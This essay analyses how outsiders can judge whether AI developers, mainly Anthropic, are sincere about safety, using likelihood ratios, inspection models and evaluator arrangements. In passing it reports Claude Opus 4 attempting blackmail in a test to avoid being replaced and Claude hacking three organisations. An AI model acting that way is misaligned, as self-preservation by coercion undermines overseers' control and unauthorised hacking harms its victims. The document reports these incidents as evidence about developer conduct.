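OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it thought ChatGPT was unlikely to become so popular. It launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and its staff have described their surprise at the response. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. If OpenAI did not foresee this at launch, Anthropic probably did not foresee it several months earlier.

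Amodei's explanation for holding Claude back suggests that Anthropic could have foreseen the cost. If he really feared that releasing it would start an arms race, he must have thought it had a reasonable chance of causing a stir, because a chatbot that nobody wanted would hardly have started one. A sceptic who says that Anthropic couldn't have foreseen the cost should therefore also doubt his explanation. The sceptic and Amodei could both be right only if Amodei expected Claude to alarm rival laboratories without attracting many customers.

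The closest thing to a public record from the time is an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, the week before Claude's launch. In it, Anthropic said it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. The essay supports the core of what Amodei said three years later, but it doesn't say what Anthropic expected the delay to cost. It was also published after ChatGPT had made the decision look noble. Board minutes or emails from 2022 would be far more useful.

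Anthropic might have waited several months to release Claude even without safety concerns. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so even a company in a hurry took seven months. When ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had held Claude for about as long. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because it had raised $580 million in April 2022.

Other companies were holding back too. Google, which had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but opened only a limited demonstration. Its subsidiary DeepMind kept its own chatbot, Sparrow, private. In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days of ridicule. An insincere developer in Anthropic's place might well have waited for another company to release a chatbot first.

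Competitors may have known about Claude before its release. One commentator put a 30% chance on the theory that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If he was right, the delay improved safety less than Anthropic hoped. Private demonstrations could also have impressed investors and recruits while Anthropic took credit for restraint. But a public launch would probably have impressed far more of them, so Anthropic gave something up by waiting.

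Anthropic did not publicise its decision to hold Claude back in 2022, even though Clark and Amodei had seen how much attention a dangerous model could attract. This counts in its favour, because a company that had waited for commercial reasons would have been tempted to advertise the delay as a sacrifice. Suppose a sincere developer had a 90% chance of waiting quietly and an insincere one had a 60% chance, since testing and fear of embarrassment gave both a reason to wait. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 50% chance of sincerity to 60%.

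Anthropic's actions after ChatGPT's launch are weaker evidence of its motives than they might seem. By then it knew that the market was huge, and it released Claude within four months. Even a sincere developer would have done this, because the arms race had already begun and waiting could no longer prevent it. Anthropic therefore never had to decide whether to keep paying a cost it knew was large for a safety benefit it still believed in.

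### Promises about the frontier

Some people in the AI safety community thought Anthropic had promised to show the same restraint in future. When the company released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and advertised it as the most intelligent model on the market, they accused Anthropic of breaking its word. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the release, led to a long argument about what the company had promised.

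According to the critics, the investor Dustin Moskovitz had understood from Amodei that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Some safety researchers said senior staff had privately given them a similar impression, but nobody could quote the words. An Anthropic employee replied that he had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and had never heard such a promise. He thought people had misunderstood general remarks about strategy and passed them on. One critic, after speaking to more of the people involved, offered to bet against this explanation. Another said a second employee had described the assurance as widespread in 2022, but the first employee had seen that statement and interpreted it differently.

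If the critics are right that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier, the promise is poor evidence of sincerity, whether or not Amodei meant it. Anthropic had no product at the time and was behind OpenAI, so it gave up almost nothing by making the promise. It gained money and the trust of safety researchers right away. An insincere developer would have been happy to promise the same thing, especially in private conversations, where nobody could enforce it.

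Breaking such a promise would be better evidence, but only if Anthropic knew what people believed. One participant pointed out that the company could have benefited from the misunderstanding without lying, by not correcting it. If its leaders knew that investors and researchers were relying on a promise they didn't intend to keep, their silence would look much worse than an honest misunderstanding, but outsiders can't tell whether they knew.

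According to the post, Claude 3 Opus made AI safer by dividing investors' money among several companies and reducing the profits OpenAI could expect. Anthropic's leaders may have believed something similar. But a company interested only in profit would have done the same thing, so acting on that belief reveals nothing about motive.

### How evidence ages

Each year, outsiders can infer less about Anthropic from its delay in releasing Claude in 2022. By April 2026, Mythos was well ahead of competing models on Anthropic's own programming tests, so the company had clearly stopped trying to stay behind the frontier. It had also weakened its earlier promises to pause when it rewrote its RSP. All seven founders still run the company, but it has gone from having nothing to sell to being worth $1.75 trillion, and most of its current shareholders did not hold shares in 2022.

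An outsider can allow for this by assuming that each year brings some chance that the old evidence stops applying, because new people have taken over or the owners want something different. Suppose that in 2022 the outsider had good evidence and was 80% sure that a company was sincere, but would return to 50% if that evidence stopped applying. After four years, the estimate falls to about 70% if the yearly chance of that happening is 10%, and to about 60% if it is 25%.

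OpenAI's early decisions have lost value faster as evidence about the company, because only three of its 11 founders were still there by the end of 2024 and the original nonprofit structure has largely gone. Altman and Brockman remain, so evidence about them has lost less of its value. Early evidence of bad behaviour loses value in the same way.

A company can also act differently while its leaders remain just as sincere about safety. Suppose they have always been willing to give up as much as 100 to delay a launch by a few months for safety. In 2022 they expected the delay to cost 50, so they waited. If the same delay now costs 5,000, they will launch.

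## Acts that cost an insincere developer more

Any company that opens its records to outside inspectors gives up some staff time, but one with something to hide also risks exposure, so it has more to lose. A step like this can therefore reveal something about a developer even if the developer takes it publicly and is praised for it.

Suppose an act costs a sincere developer *cS* and an insincere one *cI*. The insincere developer acts if the private benefit *b* is greater than *cI*, and the sincere one acts if *v* + *b* is greater than *cS*, where *v* is the value it places on safety. Even if *v* is zero, the two behave differently whenever *b* lies between *cS* and *cI*. If the costs are 20 and 80, for example, only the sincere developer acts at a benefit of 30 or 75. Praise makes the act uninformative only if it raises *b* above 80.

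A developer whose *v* is zero isn't sincere, because it won't accept a net loss. Its willingness to act shows only that it expects the act to do it little harm, probably because its records are clean. Clean records are indirect evidence of motive, since a company that skips safety measures whenever they are unprofitable will usually have more to hide than one that doesn't. In a quiet year, though, it may have nothing to hide.

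### What makes inspection expensive

The insincere developer's cost of accepting inspection is *cI* = *c0* + *q* × *m* × *L*, where *c0* is the ordinary cost of hosting inspectors, *m* is the chance that there is misconduct to find, *q* is the chance that inspectors find it if it exists, and *L* is what the developer loses if they do. For a sincere developer with a clean record, the cost is only *c0*.

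Suppose *c0* is 20, the benefit of accepting is 60, *q* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.4. With a penalty of 50, the insincere developer's cost is 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 50, or 30, so both developers accept and outsiders learn nothing. With a penalty of 300, the cost is 80, and only the sincere developer accepts. The penalty has to exceed 200 to separate the two, because at 200 the insincere developer's cost equals the benefit.

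Giving inspectors more access has the same effect as raising the penalty. Suppose a company made 1,000 safety decisions last year and is hiding five bad ones. Inspectors who examine 60 decisions at random have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the five, and those who examine 200 have a 67% chance. At a penalty of 300, the insincere developer's cost is 52 in the first case and 101 in the second. It would accept the first inspection but refuse the second, so we can infer little about a company's motives from the fact that it accepted outside evaluation unless we also know the terms.

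### Reassuring a rival

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out a version of this problem in 2000, asking how a state that means no harm can convince a rival with good reason to doubt it. His answer was that it should make a sacrifice that a state with hostile plans would find too great. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could spare those forces if it only wanted to defend itself, but not if it planned to invade Western Europe.

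Whether a cooperative step is reassuring depends on its size. Suppose a total of 100 is at stake over two rounds, an untrustworthy state can take a round's stake by cheating its partner, and the partner stops cooperating once cheated. If 30 is at stake in the first round, the state behaves well and then takes the remaining 70. If 60 is at stake, it cheats at once, because waiting would bring only 40. Good behaviour in the first round is therefore reassuring only if more than half of the total is at stake in that round.

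But a trustworthy state also has to be willing to take the risk. Suppose it expects to gain 40 from lasting cooperation, would lose the first-round stake if its partner cheated, and thinks its partner is 60% likely to be honest. At a stake of 55 it can expect to gain 2 (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 55), and at 70 it can expect to lose 4. Only stakes between 50 and 60 work, and if the two sides trusted each other less, there might be no workable stake. Outsiders should likewise discount an AI developer's openness about minor matters. An insincere company can be open while it has little to hide, then end the arrangement in the month before a launch that the inspectors would have criticised.

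Patell and Guest apply this kind of reasoning to a United States that has, or might soon have, overwhelmingly powerful AI. They warn that a state's character can change, but its power can change too. A penalty that hurts today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer or that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

Both problems apply to AI companies, and shifting power may be the worse one. Suppose a developer would gain 100 today by breaking a safety promise, with a 50% chance of paying a penalty of 300. It keeps the promise, since the expected penalty of 150 is larger than the gain. If AI systems that help build their successors raise the gain to 1,000, it breaks the promise. Outsiders who trusted it because it behaved well when the gain was 100 would have been wrong. A penalty set as a share of the company's value would grow with the gain, but a fixed dollar penalty or bad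 publicity would not.

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which make the feared action impossible instead of just discouraging it. A state might build AI systems that refuse to help it threaten other countries. Outsiders would not need to know the state's motives, but they would have to verify that the systems refused and that it had no secret ones. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably. A company's nearest equivalent would be to let an outsider block its launches.

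Despite these problems, they conclude that a modest amount of reassurance could be enough to prevent a war, because rivals may doubt that the overwhelming advantage is possible or that the United States will get it. Repeated contact also helps when a state's character may change, because it provides new evidence. An outsider assessing a company can likewise accept less than proof, as long as new evidence keeps arriving.

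### Six desks at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could supply that kind of evidence. Amodei proposed them in his essay of 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them regardless of what its competitors did. They would have employee-level access and the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day the essay appeared.

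Altman's quick agreement suggests that the announcement required little sacrifice. A sincere company and an insincere one would both make the promise if they expected it to bring more praise than trouble. The companies' conduct in the negotiations that followed is more informative. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

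By 8 October Anthropic's position had softened, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the third. Its six staff there have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They work separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see their findings, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

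OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, according to what the assessment needs |
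| What staff tell them | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

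OpenAI's rule about staff conversations probably lowers *q* more than anything else in the table. Employees often know about problems before any document describes them adequately, and a company that can decline to confirm employees' accounts keeps some control over the worst ones. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined, though. The difference between the two sets of terms is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, but OpenAI may just have had more lawsuits to worry about after the Hugging Face attack.

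Neither arrangement lets the evaluators fine a company or stop a launch, so *L* consists of whatever customers, courts and legislators do after reading a bad report. The companies also choose their evaluators. Donations fund METR, which doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but developers provide the access and free computing that its work depends on. But a developer that wanted a gentle reviewer would hardly have picked METR. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

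Giving METR access doesn't distinguish the leading companies from one another, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The cost-benefit calculation predicts this result when penalties are weak.

### What METR found, and what it couldn't print

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its first major report since Amodei's essay. The report came from an older project, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said it was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though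 the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

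Both reasons are plausible, and an insincere company would give the same ones. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. But METR could say what kind of evidence was missing and that its conclusions depended on it, so outsiders can at least tell that the report is incomplete.

Whether the report hurt Anthropic depends on the reader. A company that is accelerating while its chief executive calls for a slowdown looks reckless or hypocritical to a safety campaigner, but to an investor it looks like it is winning. Anthropic had already described a "virtuous cycle" in its filing, in which each Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint. An insincere developer about to sell shares might have been delighted to have an independent body confirm it.

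The more damaging finding drew less attention. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That finding would not make Anthropic more valuable to investors. Anthropic could have insisted on approving the text, as it had reportedly wanted to do with evaluators a month before, but it let the sentence stand. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept some embarrassment for the sake of openness, though the finding is also evidence that its risk reports need checking.

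### Employees as inspectors

Six evaluators can't read everything, but a company's employees already know most of what the evaluators would look for. Protecting employees from retaliation raises *q* cheaply. Suppose 20 people know about a safety lapse and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33%. If protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%. A company that expects to have lapses to hide should resist such protection more than one that doesn't. Employees' contracts can provide evidence of that resistance, and they are easier to inspect than the company's intentions.

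SB 53's protection for employees applies to every developer the law covers, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. A company reveals more about its motives by protecting employees beyond what the law requires, or by having protected them before the law existed. In July 2024, after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's own agreements with departing staff had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Anthropic acted promptly, but anger at OpenAI had already made such clauses risky to keep, so an insincere company would have dropped them too.

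### Honest developers with untidy records

Inspection fails as a test of sincerity mainly because honest developers may fear it too. A company that has grown quickly may have approved a launch in a chat message, overwritten its test logs, or forgotten a procedure that everyone thought was pointless. An inspector could easily mistake any of these for misconduct, and a hostile lawyer would portray them that way.

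The table adds an honest developer with untidy records to the inspection example. The chance that inspectors have something damaging to find is 40% for the insincere developer, 5% for the honest one with tidy records and 30% for the honest one with untidy records. The benefit of accepting inspection is still 60, the ordinary cost is 20, and *q* is 0.5.

| Penalty | Insincere developer's cost | Honest and untidy | Honest and tidy | Who accepts |
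|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 28 | 21 | All three |
| 250 | 70 | 58 | 26 | Both honest developers |
| 300 | 80 | 65 | 28 | Only the tidy one |
| 2,000 | 420 | 320 | 70 | Nobody |

The penalty has to be between 200 and about 267 to deter the insincere developer without also deterring the sincere but untidy one, and nobody could set it that precisely. An untidy developer that values safety highly enough would accept anyway, but outsiders would still be wrong to treat every refusal as proof of insincerity. If a third of sincere developers refuse because their records are a mess, and 30% of insincere ones accept because they happen to have nothing to hide this year, refusal lowers a 50% chance of sincerity to 32% and acceptance raises it to 69%.

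A better design would punish concealment heavily and poor record-keeping lightly. If the untidy developer stood to lose only 30 for its missing paperwork, it would lose about 25 from inspection. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart, which is a good reason to let them talk to staff as well as read files. A developer could also ask for time to report its own past mistakes before the heavier penalties apply.

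Publishing bad test results can be a misleading test of motive, because it can hurt a careful developer more than a careless one. A company that runs 100 tests may find ten alarming behaviours, while one that runs ten tests may find only one. If each published result does 5 units of damage to a company's reputation, the careful company suffers 50 units and the careless one 5.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, which disclosed that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. Many people criticised Anthropic and said they trusted the model less. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a *Fortune* column reposted by Today Headline, expresses the fear that the backlash would lead competitors to disclose less. Two competitors were already less forthcoming. Google had published its report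 on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

Anthropic kept publishing such results afterwards, which is some evidence of sincerity. But it also had a reputation for candour to protect, and frightening stories about Claude are partly advertisements for its capabilities. Outsiders could reduce the unfairness by asking how many tests a company ran before reacting to the worst result, or by having the same evaluators run the same tests on every model.

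Disclosing an accident differs from disclosing a test result because an accident often has a victim who knows about it. When Anthropic admitted in July 2026 that Claude had hacked three organisations, it may have thought that one of them would eventually notice. A victim, a leak or an investigator can expose a company that hides an accident, and the concealment then looks worse than the accident. Prompt disclosure therefore does little harm to a company with few accidents, while a company with many is badly harmed whether it discloses them or hides them.

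### Statements that shareholders can sue over

A false statement would probably cost Anthropic the most if it appeared in its share prospectus. American securities law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the prospectus contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover roughly the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offering price, unless the company shows that the fall had other causes. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so if a false statement came to light and the shares fell to 20% below the offering price, it could owe up to $16 billion.

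Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its share-offering document to risk factors, according to the Los Angeles Times, including the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Sincere and insincere developers would both include such a warning, startling as it is from a company selling shares, because it protects them from lawsuits.

A developer that makes a definite, flattering factual claim about itself takes on a risk if it knows the claim is false, and an honest developer doesn't. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed its next training run. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, as critics point out, but its lawyers had much more reason to check a claim in a prospectus than one in an essay. The law is less useful for vague promises. When trading began, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is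 necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Judges usually treat statements like that as too general to sue over, and nobody could prove when the necessary time had passed.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny next to Anthropic's revenue, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. The fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain anything substantial by breaking the law, though the publicity might. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For Anthropic, that would be about $1 billion on the nine-month figure alone, which is enough to affect what a selfish company does.

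Complying with a law reveals little about a developer's motive, because a good law makes sincere and insincere developers behave alike. But a law can make other evidence more trustworthy by penalizing lies. A company's safety reports are more credible when it faces a serious fine for lying in them than when it publishes the same reports voluntarily.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no such threat behind it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes, and promised to work with independent outside evaluators. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that the text doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, and that more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for broad access and for protection against retaliation by the companies. Signing was no harder for an insincere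 developer than for a sincere one, and refusing would have annoyed the president, so signing is no reason to think better of a company.

The accord may even have made Altman's stronger pledge harder to enforce, because a company under pressure to keep a demanding promise can point to an easier one it shares with others. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

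### The promise Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can tie its own hands, meaning make a commitment that carries a penalty only if the developer later breaks it. In the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the safeguards those levels required. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, notes that this promise could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued.

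Anthropic's promise to pause required almost no sacrifice at first, because no model was near the levels that would have triggered a pause. It brought Anthropic admiration, and other leading companies soon published similar policies. Its value as evidence depended on what Anthropic would do when keeping it required a large sacrifice, and on how much Anthropic would lose by abandoning it.

An early sign came from a smaller promise in the same document, to define the fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time Anthropic's models reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy no longer contained the promise, and that the main list of changes didn't mention its removal, though a marked-up document on the same page discussed it. A spokesperson called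 the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. If it takes seven months for anyone to publicise the removal of a promise, the threat of public anger does little to hold the company to it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the main commitment. Under the third version of the policy, it will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

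The company said that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the change was not a U-turn, but critics saw it as one. The signatories of the MisAnthropic statement accused the company of exploiting an image of safety with investors, staff and the public. They thought that being willing to slow down only when ahead was very different from being willing to slow down.

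The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made the same argument about reckless competitors in 2023. By 2026, keeping the promise had become more expensive. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February of that year, the same month it rewrote the policy, so a pause was no longer hypothetical. Its value had also grown enormously. A pause that reduced the company's value by 5% would have cost $3 billion in the spring of 2025, when it was worth roughly $60 billion, and about $88 billion at a value of $1.75 trillion. The penalty for dropping the promise, mainly criticism, had not grown to match. This is Patell and Guest's problem of shifting power at the scale of a single company.

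A sincere developer might have made the same change if it had concluded that pausing alone would do no good. If half of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would have dropped the commitment in Anthropic's position, dropping it lowers a 50% chance that Anthropic is sincere to 36%, while keeping it would have raised that chance to 83%. Anthropic gets some credit for changing the rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

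Anthropic suffered little for changing its commitment. Nobody could sue, because the commitment was voluntary, and the board could approve the change without consulting anyone who had relied on the old version. SB 53 wouldn't have helped much either, since it penalises a developer for breaking its published safety plan but lets it rewrite the plan if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The most prominent punishment was the MisAnthropic statement, which appeared nine months later on the eve of the share offering, but investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed with the statement in private but declined to sign for fear of damaging relationships or losing funding. If he is right, some of those best placed to punish Anthropic were afraid to. Others thought the charge was unfair, and the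 researcher Nathan Lambert, himself a critic of the company, found the statement too strong.

Outsiders may learn more from what replaced the promise than from the promise itself. Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, but it can't change the verdicts METR publishes on its risk reports. The new policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR already thinks Anthropic has crossed it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. An insincere developer would have an incentive to conclude that the threshold was still some way off, but six people with desks in the building are in a position to disagree.

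## Weighing a developer's whole record

An outsider who has judged a developer's acts one at a time can combine the judgements by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the acts are independent. In the example of the refused contract, a sincere developer was 1.6 times as likely to refuse as an insincere one. Five independent acts with that ratio give a combined ratio of 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, which raises a 50% chance of sincerity to 91%.

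Acts are independent if, once the outsider assumes a motive, learning about one doesn't change how likely she thinks the next is. Independence fails when several acts share a cause other than the motive.

### One strategy behind five acts

An insincere developer might decide that it can earn more as the industry's careful company. It would then withhold a model, refuse a customer, back a bill, publish long reports and give away some shares, because all five build the same reputation. An outsider who hears about these acts learns only that the company chose this strategy. If a sincere developer would take all five with probability 0.8, and an insincere one would adopt the strategy with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio for the five together is only 1.6.

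Even a fairly uncommon strategy causes most of this loss of evidence. Suppose a quarter of insincere developers follow it and take each act with probability 0.95, while the rest take each act with probability 0.35. The average insincere developer still takes any one act half the time. A sincere developer takes it 80% of the time, so each act alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. But a sincere developer that decides each case separately takes all five 33% of the time, and an insincere one does so 20% of the time, so the joint ratio is only about 1.7. If one insincere developer in 20 followed the strategy and the average stayed at 0.5, the joint ratio would be about 5.3.

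A sixth act that also builds the brand wouldn't strengthen the evidence of sincerity. Nearly all the insincere developers that took the first five are brand-builders, so they would take the sixth about 94% of the time, more often than a sincere developer would. An act that does nothing for the brand is much stronger evidence. If a sincere developer would take it half the time and a brand-builder one time in ten, its likelihood ratio is 5, which is higher than the combined ratio of the five publicised acts.

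Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks one possible common cause is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from hacking incidents, surveillance and the military use of AI, which suits the companies (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). This could explain many essays and speeches, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon well, because that dispute put surveillance and autonomous weapons in the news for weeks.

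### Two lists of nine

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, each drew up a list of the company's conduct over the previous year. On 19 October Calvin, unhappy with the company's defence of its leaked draft bill, wrote that it was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin. Amodei answered him two days later.

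Calvin's list, as thezvi reproduces it, had nine items:

1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips.
2. Deals for $500 billion of computing.
3. Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks.
4. Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research.
5. The rewritten RSP.
6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployments.
7. A letter telling Congress that Claude's hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which the company later walked back.
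8. The comment "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord.
9. The draft bill.

Amodei said the first four were ordinary business and predated his September call to slow the industry down. He defended the RSP changes and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

He also offered nine acts of his own, which he said were commercially costly and "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Six of them are familiar: support for SB 53, strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, the refusal of Chinese-controlled customers and the gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock. The others were:

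- An essay in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he asked for the government to have the power to block model releases, and for which he says critics attacked the company intensely.
- Continued support for controls on chip exports to China, despite the objections of industry partners on whom Anthropic depends heavily.
- Long reports and system cards about the risks of its models.

Amodei correctly pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his decisions, but a critic would also need nine separate arguments to show that each motive was strong enough to outweigh the sacrifice. The branding theory appeals to critics partly because it requires only one argument. It fits the gift of stock and the long reports well, but it fits the filters and the quarrel with chip suppliers less well, because neither makes Anthropic look good to the people it annoys.

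Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, didn't think any of the nine was a "nefarious scheme", but he did think other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic's hand in several cases, including in ways that aren't obvious to the public. A forced act has a likelihood ratio of 1, because sincere and insincere developers would both do it. Suppose that, given a free choice, a sincere developer would act 80% of the time and an insincere one 20%, for a ratio of 4. If there is a 40% chance that the company had no choice, the sincere developer acts 88% of the time and the insincere one 52%, and the ratio falls to 1.7. An outsider can make this discount without suspecting anyone of bad faith.

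### Counting both kinds of decision

Companies publicise the sacrifices they made, and critics collect the ones the companies declined to make. A long list can be as uninformative as a single published decision if it was selected from enough decisions. Suppose a sincere company put safety first in 20 of its 30 decisions last year and an insincere company did so in 10 of 30. Either could publish nine sacrifices, and a critic of either could publish nine lapses. An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's sincerity from the length of Amodei's list or Calvin's.

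She can avoid both kinds of selection by listing the decisions before she knows how they turn out. At the start of the year she might write down every expected model launch, risk report, policy revision and vote on an AI bill, and add a rule for surprises, such as any incident companies must report to the authorities. For each decision she notes which choice would count as putting safety first and how likely each kind of developer is to make it. At the end of the year she scores them all, including those no journalist noticed.

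Suppose an assessor lists 12 independent decisions by a developer. A sincere developer would put safety first in each with probability 0.6, and an insincere one with probability 0.4. This developer did so in eight of the 12. Each good decision has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of sincerity and each lapse has a ratio of 2/3, so the combined ratio is about 5.1, which raises a 50% chance of sincerity to 84%. Counting only the eight good decisions would have given 96%, and counting only the four lapses would have given 16%.

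The choice of period matters too. Calvin and Amodei both considered only the past year, which left out the Claude model that Anthropic did not release in 2022 and the company's agreements with departing staff. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post that summarises another critic's case, reports that Anthropic had concealed the agreements' clauses barring criticism, and that former employees dispute its claim that the wording was ambiguous.

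### The same lists, sorted by test

Nobody listed Anthropic's decisions in advance, but an outsider can still sort the 18 items by the four tests rather than by size. Two of the tests apply in reverse to lapses. A lapse is more informative when the company expected few people to see it, or when the safe choice would have hurt mainly a developer that meant to break its word.

| Test | Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
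|---|---|---|
| Small audience, or little praise expected | Biological filters | Letter to Congress; draft bill |
| Cost fell on the leaders themselves | None | None |
| Cost came before the benefit was foreseeable | Pentagon refusal, in part | None |
| Heavier for an insincere developer | Reports and system cards, where outsiders can check them; the call for power to block releases, if it became law | RSP rewrite; compliance framework |
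| None of the four | SB 53; Mythos delay; export controls; Chinese-controlled customers; 5% of stock | Chip team; $500 billion of computing; Claude's 26%; computing for AI research; "second place" comment |

The two largest sums in the exchange both belong in the bottom row, because shareholders will pay for most of the 5% gift and a company with any motive would want $500 billion of computing. Amodei's own theory also predicts much of Calvin's list. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises standards for everyone. He says this works far better if that company is at the frontier, so a sincere believer in the theory would buy the same chips as a cynic.

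The compliance framework is in the fourth row because Anthropic wrote it to satisfy SB 53, so breaking a promise in it can bring a fine. Leaving promises out is therefore slightly suspicious, but a cautious lawyer would also leave out anything the law didn't require.

An outsider should score Amodei's June essay and the draft bill together, because the bill set a very high threshold for using the power he requested in the essay.

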